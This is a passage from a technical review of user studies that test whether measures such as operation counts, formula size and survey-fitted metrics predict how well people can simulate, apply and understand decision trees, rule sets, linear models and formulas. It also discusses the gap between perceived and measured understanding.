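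## Do operation counts predict what people can do?

Slack and colleagues tested the runtime operation count as a proxy for interpretability by asking 1,000 people to run three kinds of model by hand. They checked whether people took longer and made more mistakes when there were more operations.

### How the experiment worked

Slack and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online study platform, and paid them $3.50 each. Participants needed at least a high school education because the tasks involved arithmetic. Everyone worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. For each model, they did a simulation task with a yes-or-no answer, then the "what if" task with one input number slightly changed.

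The tree appeared as an ordinary diagram. The other two models came as worksheets with a blank for each intermediate result, and the network's worksheet had one page per layer. In the "what if" task, participants could see the numbers they had already filled in but had no blanks for redoing the calculation.

Slack and colleagues used artificial data with two, three or five inputs labelled with letters, so knowledge of subjects such as loans or medicine did not help participants. They made the data simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so the three kinds of model did not differ in accuracy. Models with more inputs required more operations. The researchers had planned to test up to ten inputs but dropped this because people took too long in pilot studies.

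The researchers chose eight pairs of inputs for each model. The right answer was yes for half of the original inputs and half of the changed ones, and the change reversed the answer in half of the pairs. Someone who guessed would therefore be right half the time on each task and right on both tasks a quarter of the time. Always answering that the change made no difference would do no better than guessing.

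Before collecting the data, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate as the operation count rose. They analysed the answers of the 930 participants who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort.

### How many people got the answers right

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Guessing |
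|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) | 50% |
| "What if" | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) | 50% |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) | 25% |

Participants did better with trees than with either other model on every row, by margins far too large to be chance. They also did clearly better with the regression than with the network on the "what if" task and on both tasks together. But on simulation, the regression's lead of 36 people could easily be chance, and Slack and colleagues suggest the two worksheets may have been too similar for a difference to show. People did not do measurably better than guessing on the "what if" task with the network.

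Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, and conclude that trees and logistic regressions are locally interpretable while networks are not. Their test sets a low bar, because a model passes if people do reliably better than a coin flip. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, a score of 77% would mean that about 54% of participants worked it out and another 23% guessed correctly. By the same reasoning, only 27% would have successfully simulated the regression and 20% the network. The regression had at most five inputs and came with a worksheet that spelled out every step, so these results hardly show that it is easy to simulate.

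These results may slightly understate how well people can answer "what if" questions about networks, though. The task assumes that people already know the original output, but 374 participants got the network's original output wrong. Of the 556 who got it right, 337 (61%) also answered the "what if" question correctly, which is better than guessing. The same calculation gives 72% for the regression and 83% for the tree, so the order of the models stays the same. People who got the first answer right are probably better at arithmetic than the rest, so 61% is probably too high an estimate for people in general.

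A "what if" question can also be much easier than you would expect from its operation count. On one of the network worksheets, an input changes from −85 to −89. Before the change, all three units in the second layer output zero. Two of them had totals of about −221 and −85, which the network had replaced with zero, and such a small change couldn't bring either total above zero. The third had weights of zero, so its inputs made no difference, and the answer stays "no". A participant who noticed this only had to look at a few numbers, while a computer would run all 47 operations again.

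### Whether the count or the kind of model made the difference

As predicted, people took longer when there were more operations, and some needed more than 30 minutes to simulate a network. As Slack and colleagues acknowledge, this increase in time is not very surprising, because the worksheets made people carry out the operations one by one.

People spent much less time on the "what if" task than on simulation for all three models, which suggests that they weren't simply redoing the calculation. But Slack and colleagues found that people took longer on the "what if" task when the simulation involved more operations, most clearly for trees.

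As predicted, people clearly made more mistakes on longer paths in trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. The paper's abstract leaves out this qualification and says that accuracy decreases as the number of operations increases.

Combining the three kinds of model doesn't solve the problem. Every network had a higher count than every regression, and people did worse with networks. The higher counts might explain this, but so might any other difference between networks and regressions, such as people having to carry results from one page to the next with networks. Researchers would need regressions and networks with the same counts to tell these explanations apart.

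The same problem affects the suggestion by Slack and colleagues that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, but the study included no other models of that size, partly because they would have been hard to display. A lopsided tree, in which each question either gives the answer or leads to one more question, could provide the missing comparison. By the formula $3d+2$, a leaf at depth 33 takes 101 operations, but the whole tree has only 33 questions and would fit on a page or two.

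Comparing trees with regressions gives some reason to doubt that the operation count predicts what people can do across different kinds of model. By the earlier counts, the two example paths through a tree take 17 and 32 operations, and the regression with five inputs takes 15 or 26. People did far better with trees, even though trees and regressions had similar counts if these examples are typical.

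Accuracy should fall as the count rises because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A person who makes a mistake on 1% of steps will complete 17 steps correctly 84% of the time, and 32 steps 72% of the time. But not every mistake changes the answer. A small slip in a multiplication often leaves a regression's total on the same side of zero, while a wrong turn in a tree leads to a different leaf. This may be why only trees showed the trend. Slack and colleagues also suggest that regressions and networks covered a narrower range of counts, and that some participants may not have understood the worksheets.

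### Two formulas that the measures rank in opposite orders

Even if accuracy fell steadily with the count for every kind of model, some operations could still be much harder for people than others. Compare $\sin(\cos x)$ with $x_1+2x_2+3x_3+4x_4$. The first has three symbols, two of which are operations. The second has four variables, three constants, three multiplications and three additions, or 13 symbols in all. The survey formula that Virgolin and colleagues fitted in 2020 gives the sum a score of

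$$79.1-0.2\times13-0.5\times6=73.5.$$

For $\sin(\cos x)$, the score is 70.7 after the deductions for size, operations and non-arithmetic operations. Nesting lowers it by another 4.5 points if we count nested pairs, or by 9 points if we use the longest chain.

| Measure | $\sin(\cos x)$ | $x_1+2x_2+3x_3+4x_4$ | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula size | 3 | 13 | $\sin(\cos x)$ |
| Number of operations | 2 | 6 | $\sin(\cos x)$ |
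| Survey formula, counting nested pairs | 66.2 | 73.5 | The sum |
| Survey formula, using the longest chain | 61.7 | 73.5 | The sum |

The operation count favours $\sin(\cos x)$ only because it treats a sine or cosine as one step. For $x$ between −1 and 1, someone without a calculator could use the approximations

$$\cos x\approx 1-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^4}{24},\qquad \sin y\approx y-\frac{y^3}{6}+\frac{y^5}{120}.$$

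If they reuse the powers they have already calculated, the cosine takes six arithmetic operations and the sine takes seven. The total is 13 operations, compared with six for the sum, and the count agrees with the survey formula.

Which formula is easier depends on the question and the tools. With a calculator, finding $\sin(\cos 2)\approx-0.40$ takes two function keys, which may be quicker than three multiplications and three additions. Without one, most people can work out that the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a sum of 30, but few can calculate the sine.

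"What if" questions are much easier to answer for the sum, because raising $x_2$ by 1 always adds 2. Raising $x$ by 1 lowers $\sin(\cos x)$ if $x$ starts at 2 (from −0.40 to −0.84) but raises it if $x$ starts at 4 (from −0.61 to 0.28). However, a reader who knows that sines and cosines stay between −1 and 1 can see immediately that $\sin(\cos x)$ is bounded.

The survey formula's ranking therefore seems right for most questions people would answer without a calculator. But the scores differ by only 7 or 12 points, less than the metric's typical error, so they alone are weak evidence about this pair.

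### New concepts, longer rules and repeated variables

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures how much different kinds of complexity slow people down, using the experiments on imaginary aliens mentioned earlier. The models were decision sets. A typical rule says that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants certain kinds of food. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could change one property at a time.

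The experiments came in three pairs, each with one experiment about food and one about medicine. The first pair varied the size of the decision set, from two to ten rules and from two to five terms in each rule's output. The second varied the number of new concepts, from one to five. For example, a decision set that uses the condition "windy and grumpy, or coughing" in several rules can either repeat it in full each time or define it once as "restless" and use that word in the rules. The third varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

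Participants did the three tasks described earlier. They made a recommendation (simulation), checked one (verification) and said whether changing one fact would alter the verdict (counterfactual, which resembles the "what if" task).

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but kept only 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can already handle logical rules. Participants were supposed to put accuracy first and speed second.

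The table shows the estimated effect on the time taken to answer correctly. The last column indicates whether the effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Change to the decision set | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | In both domains |
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 | In one of the two domains |
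| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 | In one of the two domains |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 | In neither |

One new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra rules. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added about nine. Researchers who train decision sets often try to reduce overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and to how the rules introduce new concepts.

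But that comparison isn't entirely fair to new concepts. In the design that Lage and colleagues describe in their technical report, participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer, but could skip an extra rule as soon as they saw that it didn't apply. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of steps people had to carry out, which an operation count is supposed to capture.

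The effect of naming a concept is harder to reconcile with an operation count. The condition "windy and grumpy, or coughing" has two Boolean operations. If it is written out in two rules, a program that checks both will execute four operations. If the condition is instead named "restless", the program can compute it once and store the result, which takes only two. People were slower with the named version, by 13 seconds in the medicine experiment and 8 seconds in the food experiment.

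This surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected names to help. They suggest that definitions make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. They also wonder whether the result would change if the concept were familiar or appeared more often. Participants had to learn each new concept for a single question, whereas a doctor already knows what "hypertension" means.

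The effects on accuracy were much weaker. None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect, and there was no clear trend. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so people dealt with harder rules by taking longer.

The experiments can't rule out a moderate loss of accuracy, though. If 80% of people answer correctly with one new concept, the estimate from the medicine experiment implies that about 78% would with five, but the margin of error extends down to about 71%.

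An earlier round of these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), recruited 600 people and found that accuracy fell slightly as the explanation got longer and rose slightly with the number of new concepts. Neither pattern was significant in the 2019 results, so both may have been due to chance or to differences between the two designs.

The task affected accuracy more than the rules did. In the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 76% lower on the counterfactual task than on simulation for medicine, and 82% lower for food. The counterfactual task also took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer across the six experiments. In the study by Slack and colleagues, the "what if" task was quicker than simulation. The results probably differ because their participants had just worked through the original input, while those in the alien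 experiments saw a new alien in every question and had to work out the verdict both before and after the change.

### The length of a path and the size of a tree

A tree with more leaves usually has longer paths too, so an experiment has to separate the two to show which one makes a question harder. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) separated them by asking about leaves at different depths in trees of the same size. The trees sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. The respondents were 69 researchers, university staff and students, mostly in computing, and 52 of them completed the whole survey.

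In the simplest task, respondents used the tree to classify an animal. They took significantly longer to reach deeper leaves in 13 of 18 comparisons. Each extra level adds three operations to the count that Slack and colleagues use, so this result supports the count. It is stronger evidence than their own study provides, because the same people answered questions at different depths while the kind of model and the number of leaves stayed the same.

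Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only if the answer wasn't close to the top of the tree. For a single prediction, path length is therefore a better guide to difficulty than tree size.

The number of leaves mattered more for questions about the tree as a whole. Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to find an unusual property of a class, such as flightlessness in birds, which meant searching the whole tree. Counting the operations in a single prediction doesn't measure that search. Leaf count also best predicted how comprehensible people rated a tree, with a correlation of 0.97.

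| Task | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features must change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

As in the alien experiments, accuracy depended more on the task than on the structure of the model. People classified animals almost perfectly at every depth, so that task couldn't have shown a fall in accuracy. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to be lower for deeper leaves, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Slack and colleagues found a clearer fall, perhaps because their participants had less training and used less familiar inputs. Their trees may also have been harder, since one of their example paths was ten levels deep, while the deepest question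 in the animal survey was at level seven.

In the second task, respondents had to click once for every level, so they spent part of the extra time clicking.

Piltaver and colleagues also found that negation made a statement harder to check. It affected time, perceived difficulty and accuracy more than a longer path or extra leaves or branches did. A "not" is one Boolean operation, while another level in a tree takes three, so an operation count would rank the longer path as harder. The negation was in the statement rather than in the tree, but a rule containing "not" might well cause the same difficulty.

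### The same rule in a different layout

People can also find the same rule easier in one format than in another. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and lists of rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011). Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements and decided whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Piltaver and colleagues summarise the results as favouring decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry.

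An operation count could easily give the opposite ranking. Suppose someone rewrites the earlier loan tree as a table with one row for each leaf. For the applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 12,000 and three years in the job, a program that reads the table from top to bottom makes one comparison in the first row, two in the second and three in each of the last two. The total is nine, compared with three for the tree. A person can rule out several rows at a glance, so the extra comparisons may add very little effort.

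Other research also suggests that layout matters. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so understanding the tenth rule means keeping the first nine in mind.

Larger models aren't always harder to understand. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. A shorter explanation takes less time to read but may leave out something the reader needs.

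### Fewer inputs, and seeing the calculation

The strongest evidence on the size of linear models comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

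In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw what it actually predicted and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

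This fits the operation count, since the two-feature model takes four operations (two multiplications and two additions) and the eight-feature model takes 16. But people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw none. Those who saw no weights couldn't do the calculation, so they presumably relied on what they had learned from the practice examples. Those who saw the weights may have tried the calculation and then done it badly or given up. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, but they found the same difference in both experiments.

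Being able to simulate the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a two-feature model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than they were.

The researchers also tested whether people could spot a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the weights might have been expected to help them notice the problem.

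Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the model distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Neither change altered the model or the number of operations needed to run it.

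## Do the survey answers measure understanding?

In their 2020 survey, Virgolin and colleagues tested what respondents could do with formulas and asked them how confident they were, but did not ask which formulas they found interpretable. They multiplied the test result by the confidence rating to get a single label. The survey formula predicts that label, so it can only be as good a measure as the label is.

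A good reason to test people instead of asking for their opinions is that someone can feel that they understand a model and still be unable to use it. *Comprehensibility of classification trees survey design validation* argues that people's performance on suitable tasks is an indirect but objective measure of how comprehensible a decision tree is. The 2020 survey takes the same approach to formulas, but its label also depends on confidence, which is a matter of opinion.

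### Multiplying correctness by confidence

Suppose people answer 60% of the questions about one group of formulas correctly, and their mean confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.67. That group's label is 0.40. A second group with 90% correct answers and a mean confidence of 0.44 also gets a label of 0.40, so the metric is trained to rate the two groups as equally interpretable.

A doctor using a formula from the first group would often misread it and feel fairly sure of the result. A doctor using one from the second group would nearly always be right but might waste time double-checking. A hospital would probably prefer the second formula but couldn't identify it from the label.

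The product gives strange results at the extremes. If everyone answers correctly but picks the lowest confidence rating, the label is 0. If everyone guesses and picks the highest rating, the label is about 0.25. The survey's labels ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9, so neither extreme occurred, but the same distortion affects less extreme groups to a smaller degree.

Virgolin and colleagues also multiplied each group's average correctness by its average confidence, which discards the connection between the two in each answer. For example, two groups might each give five right answers and five wrong ones. People in the first group are completely sure of the right answers and completely unsure of the wrong ones, while in the second group it's the other way round. Both groups have 50% correct answers and a mean confidence of 0.5, so both get a label of 0.25. Multiplying correctness by confidence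 for each answer and then averaging would give 0.5 for the first group and 0 for the second.

The label also leaves out time, although simulatability depends on finishing in reasonable time. A formula that takes ten minutes should score worse than one that takes ten seconds. Time may also be a more sensitive measure than accuracy, since harder rules in the experiments on imaginary aliens slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate.

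### Guessing and mixed questions

The share of correct answers includes lucky guesses, which succeed a quarter of the time. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses, the share who know it is

$$\frac{c-0.25}{0.75},$$

where $c$ is the share of correct answers. By this estimate, 60% correct means that 47% knew the answer, and 90% correct means that 87% did.

This correction can change the order of the formulas because the label includes confidence as well as correctness. For example, the two groups that tied at 0.40 would score 0.31 and 0.38. If the label were correctness alone, the correction would stretch the scale but keep the order the same.

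Real respondents also make partly informed guesses. On the sample question about $5\sin^{0.5}(x-3.14)$, someone who can work out only that the function is bounded is left with two options and a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Pooling the two kinds of question also makes the label for the same kind of formula depend on how many of each question a group happens to contain. Suppose 90% of people can calculate the output of a certain kind of formula, but only 50% can say whether it is bounded. If a group of twelve answers has nine about outputs and three about boundedness, the expected share correct is 80%. With three about outputs and nine about boundedness, it is 60%. At a confidence of 0.75, the labels would be 60 and 45 points.

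The mix should be fairly even in large groups, but it could easily be lopsided in the smallest ones. Pooling also assumes that the two abilities go together, rather than using the data to find out whether they do. Virgolin and colleagues don't test this assumption in the paper.

### What the variables stood for, and who answered

The formulas used variables such as $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had no real-world meaning. This kept outside knowledge from influencing the answers, but the survey tested only part of decomposability because it did not test whether the inputs make sense on their own.

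*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) develops a questionnaire to measure how well people understand a model's inputs. In its example, a loan applicant can easily understand a refusal based on "insufficient income", but one based on "low character" is harder to understand. The survey formula would give the same score to two formulas that differed only in this input.

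The later study of personal metrics also lacked domain experts. Virgolin and colleagues describe this, together with the use of rather general features, as the study's main limitation. They expect that experts would prefer personalised formulas more strongly.

The respondents came mostly from universities and a mathematics forum. The web page drew the questions at random, so strong and weak respondents should be spread fairly evenly across the formulas, and the recruitment probably didn't favour one kind of formula directly. But the recruitment may still have affected the weights. The sample question with the answer −41 is quick for someone who remembers that the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, but very hard otherwise. If many respondents remembered such values, the survey would underestimate how hard other readers find a cosine.

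The constants probably made this worse. The survey's only non-integer constants were 3.14 and 6.28, which are convenient inside a sine or cosine. A formula learned from data is more likely to contain something like $\cos(x_2-2.7)$, where remembering a few values of cosine doesn't help.

### Three features that measure nearly the same thing

The survey formula appears to separately penalize a formula's size, its number of operations and its number of non-arithmetic operations, but any two of these counts nearly always determine the third.

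Every symbol in a formula, except the operation carried out last, is an input to some operation. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division take two inputs each, while a sine, cosine or square root takes one. If all non-arithmetic operations take one input, the size is therefore

$$\ell = 1+2(n_o-n_{nao})+n_{nao} = 1+2n_o-n_{nao}.$$

The fraction $\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$ has five operations, one of them non-arithmetic, so its size is 1 + 10 − 1 = 10. Powers were the one exception in the survey, because they take two inputs. If they count as non-arithmetic, the true size is the equation's result plus 1 for each power.

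For formulas without powers, many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same scores. The table shows the published weights and two alternatives.

| Version | Constant | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic operations | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 79.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −4.5 |
| No weight on size | 78.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −4.5 |
| Positive weight on size | 78.6 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −4.5 |

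All three versions give the fraction 71.2 points if only nested pairs count as nesting. But the published version seems to show that longer formulas are harder to interpret, the second that length makes no difference, and the third that longer formulas are easier. Only the formulas with powers could help choose between these versions. Otherwise, the choice depends on details of the fitting method, such as the penalty on large coefficients.

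Virgolin and colleagues interpret the weights as showing that each feature contributes to lowering interpretability. The survey can't support that claim for size, because size rarely changes unless the number or type of operations also changes. The survey can estimate the combined effect of a whole change to a formula, so that is the better result to quote. In all three versions, adding a variable to a sum lowers the interpretability score by 0.9 points, and adding an isolated sine lowers it by 4.1.

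The overlap does little harm when a program uses the metric to search for formulas, since the search needs only the total score.

### What 73 points can support

The survey formula has an $R^2$ of about 0.5, which means it explains about half of the variance in the labels. Its typical error is only about 29% smaller than the error from predicting the average label every time, because typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance.

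Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the labels. For example, a group with ten answers, 70% of them correct, and a mean confidence of 0.75 has a label of about 53 points. If the survey were repeated with similar people, chance alone would typically move this label by about 11 points. For a group of 37 answers, the label would typically move by about 6 points. No metric can predict these random differences, so the survey formula may predict people's true average performance somewhat better than its $R^2$ suggests.

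The estimate of $R^2$ is uncertain. By a standard approximation, a value of 0.5 from 73 independent points is compatible with true values from about 0.35 to 0.65. The actual range is probably wider, because Virgolin and colleagues weighted some points more than others.

Leaving out one group at a time tests whether the metric works for combinations of features it hasn't seen. It doesn't test whether the metric works for new people, since the same respondents contributed to both the groups used for fitting and the group left out. The paper doesn't report how well formula size alone would predict the same labels. That comparison would be the simplest way to show that learning the weights was worth the effort.

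Virgolin and colleagues call the small number of respondents a clear limitation, because it left them with a small dataset and only four features. They defend the linear fit as readable, with a decent $R^2$. This defence is reasonable, since the metric did about as well on the groups left out as on those used for fitting, which gives no sign of overfitting.

More respondents would make the weights more precise and allow more features, but would not solve the problems with the label. Even with a million answers, 60% correct at high confidence would count the same as 90% correct at low confidence.

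### Whether people prefer the models they can use

Multiplying correctness and confidence would matter less if the two always rose and fell together, and if people also preferred the formulas they could use. Huysmans and colleagues' comparison of tables, trees and rules supports this in one respect. They found that larger models led to slower, less accurate answers and lower confidence, though the relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

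That summary comes from *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), which separates two properties that researchers often combine. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. The correct answers in the 2020 survey measure something close to comprehensibility, but the survey does not measure plausibility.

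Preferences can depend on how much people know about the subject. As Fürnkranz and colleagues report, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students in 2011 to compare trees and sets of rules learned from two datasets, one about labour and the other about contact lenses. The researchers expected the students to know something about labour but to be unfamiliar with contact lenses. The students found larger models easier to understand for labour and smaller ones easier for contact lenses.

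Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and attributes may have helped students follow decisions about a familiar subject. But the comparison has only one dataset of each kind, so another difference between them could explain the reversal. The study also measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether students could use the larger models better.

Experts can also object to models for being too short. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected decision-tree rules for this reason. They preferred a method that showed how every attribute counted for or against the conclusion.

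Fürnkranz and colleagues tested more directly whether people prefer longer or shorter rules. They showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that applied to the same or a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule says that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule says that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Workers said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

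The researchers then used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure the correlation between the difference in length and the preference. Its value runs from −1 (people always prefer the shorter rule) to 1 (they always prefer the longer one).

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation with length | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | No |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | Yes |
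| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | No |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | Yes |

People found longer rules more plausible in two of the four subject areas, and did not find shorter rules more plausible in any. But longer rules take more work to apply because they have more conditions to check. A metric fitted to these preferences would sometimes rate longer rules as more interpretable, while one based on the number of operations would rate them as less interpretable.

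The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated all 250 judgements as separate data points, so the result may depend more on a few unusual pairs than its statistical significance suggests.

A second experiment suggested that people may have preferred longer rules partly because they misunderstood them. In everyday language, "friends and colleagues" usually means people who are one or the other, but in a rule, "and" means that both conditions must hold. Someone who reads it the everyday way may think that adding a condition makes a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore gave a new group of workers test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not both be true. Workers had to notice this to pass.

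Among people who passed the stricter test, the correlation fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for city rules and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushroom rules. More people failed this test (31% for cities and 44% for mushrooms) than the earlier one (11% and 13%), so the two groups who passed may have differed in other ways. Still, the drop suggests that people can prefer a model partly because they have misread it, and a study that measured only preference would count this as evidence of interpretability.

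People's answers also depend on what they know about a rule's accuracy. For film ratings, Fürnkranz and colleagues told another group of workers how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. One rule was right for 52% of 995 films, and another for 53% of 55 films. These workers tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but not rules based on more films. They were judging how convincing each rule was, which differs from how easily they could apply it.

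### When people only think they understand

Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't test whether their workers could apply the rules. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured performance and perceived understanding in the same 200 people. Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that had supposedly determined the decision.

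The researchers assigned each person to one of four levels of heatmap accuracy. At the highest level, the heatmap was centred on the correct stretch. At the others, they shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped with that stretch. Participants predicted the AI's decisions for 20 practice lines with feedback and 20 test lines without it. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked.

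The table compares three of the levels. Guessing would give 50% correct predictions.

| Overlap of the heatmap | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

With the less accurate heatmaps, people did barely better than guessing, and nobody at the 70% or 55% level predicted more than 75% of the test lines correctly. Even so, well over a third said they understood how the AI worked. (At the 85% level, people predicted 62.5% correctly, and the study couldn't establish whether that was a real drop from 69%.)

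The ratings agreed well with one another, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with correct predictions were at most 0.24 on average across the four levels. The connection was clearer only at the 100% level, where the correlations were 0.28 to 0.43. Several questions about perceived understanding can therefore produce consistent answers that are only weakly related to performance.

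Two tests of understanding also gave different results. At the 100% level, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the test lines correctly, but only 12 of them described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that an abstract pattern is hard to put into words, so some of the 11 may have understood more than they could say. Others may have learned how to use the heatmap without learning how the AI made its decisions.

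Other research has found that perceived and measured understanding can move in opposite directions. *Better Together?* (2024) cites one study in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but lowered their ratings of how well they understood. In another study it cites, people who received no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who received a faithful one. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes "illusory confidence", in which people believe they understand a model better than they do.

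One likely reason is that learning more about a model reveals how much is left to understand. *Better Together?* recommends also asking people how much of the relevant information they think they have. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tests a chatbot that guides people through AI explanations, similarly suggests that telling people about an explanation's limits may make them notice its gaps more. Participants found the chatbot more useful than a plain statement of those limits, but they didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand.

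The same thing could happen with formulas. Someone who forgets that negative numbers have no real square root might be certain that $5\sin^{0.5}(x-3.14)$ is always defined. A better mathematician would check where the sine is negative and might still be a little unsure of the answer. In such cases, multiplying by confidence adds error to the label.

The heatmap results may not apply directly to the 2020 survey. Baer and colleagues asked for a general judgement at the end, whereas the survey asked how confident people were in each answer, which is more specific and probably easier to judge. The 2020 respondents had also just tried to answer questions, which gave them more to base a rating on. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, asked people to rate their understanding before and after six test questions, and used only the later ratings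 in its analysis.

Both that study and *Conversational Explanations* (2025) keep the two measures separate, and the latter treats self-reported comprehension as a supplement to objective tests. Researchers could do the same with the 2020 survey, because Virgolin and colleagues published the answers along with their code. They could fit one metric to correctness and another to confidence, then check whether the two metrics rank formulas in the same order.

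## Does a metric hold for other tasks, readers and kinds of model?

The survey formula is based on one group's answers to two kinds of question about small formulas. Instead of assuming that such a metric carries over, researchers can test people on the candidate models during the search. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) did this with decision trees in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, and their results are evidence on whether one proxy suits every dataset.

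### User studies inside the search

The method looks for the model $M$ that maximises

$$p(X\mid M)\,p(M),$$

where $p(X\mid M)$ measures how well the model fits the data $X$, and the *prior* $p(M)$ is larger for more interpretable models. Normally a researcher writes down the prior in advance, for example as a penalty on the number of coefficients. Lage and colleagues estimate it from the time people take to work out the model's output. For an input $x$, the score is

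$$\max\bigl(0,\;T_{\max}-\bar t(x,M)\bigr),$$

where $\bar t$ is the average time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. Averaging over a sample of inputs gives the model's overall score.

Every score requires a user study, while training a model takes little compute, so the method trains the models first. Lage and colleagues trained 500 trees on each dataset, varying settings such as the maximum depth, which ranged from 1 to 7. They considered only trees that passed an accuracy threshold of 95% for data on whether mushrooms are poisonous and 80% for census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year.

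A statistical method called a *Gaussian process* then uses the response times for the trees tested so far to predict the time for each remaining tree. It assumes that trees that rely on the same inputs take similar times. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and people next see the tree with the lowest value of

$$\mu-\kappa\sigma,$$

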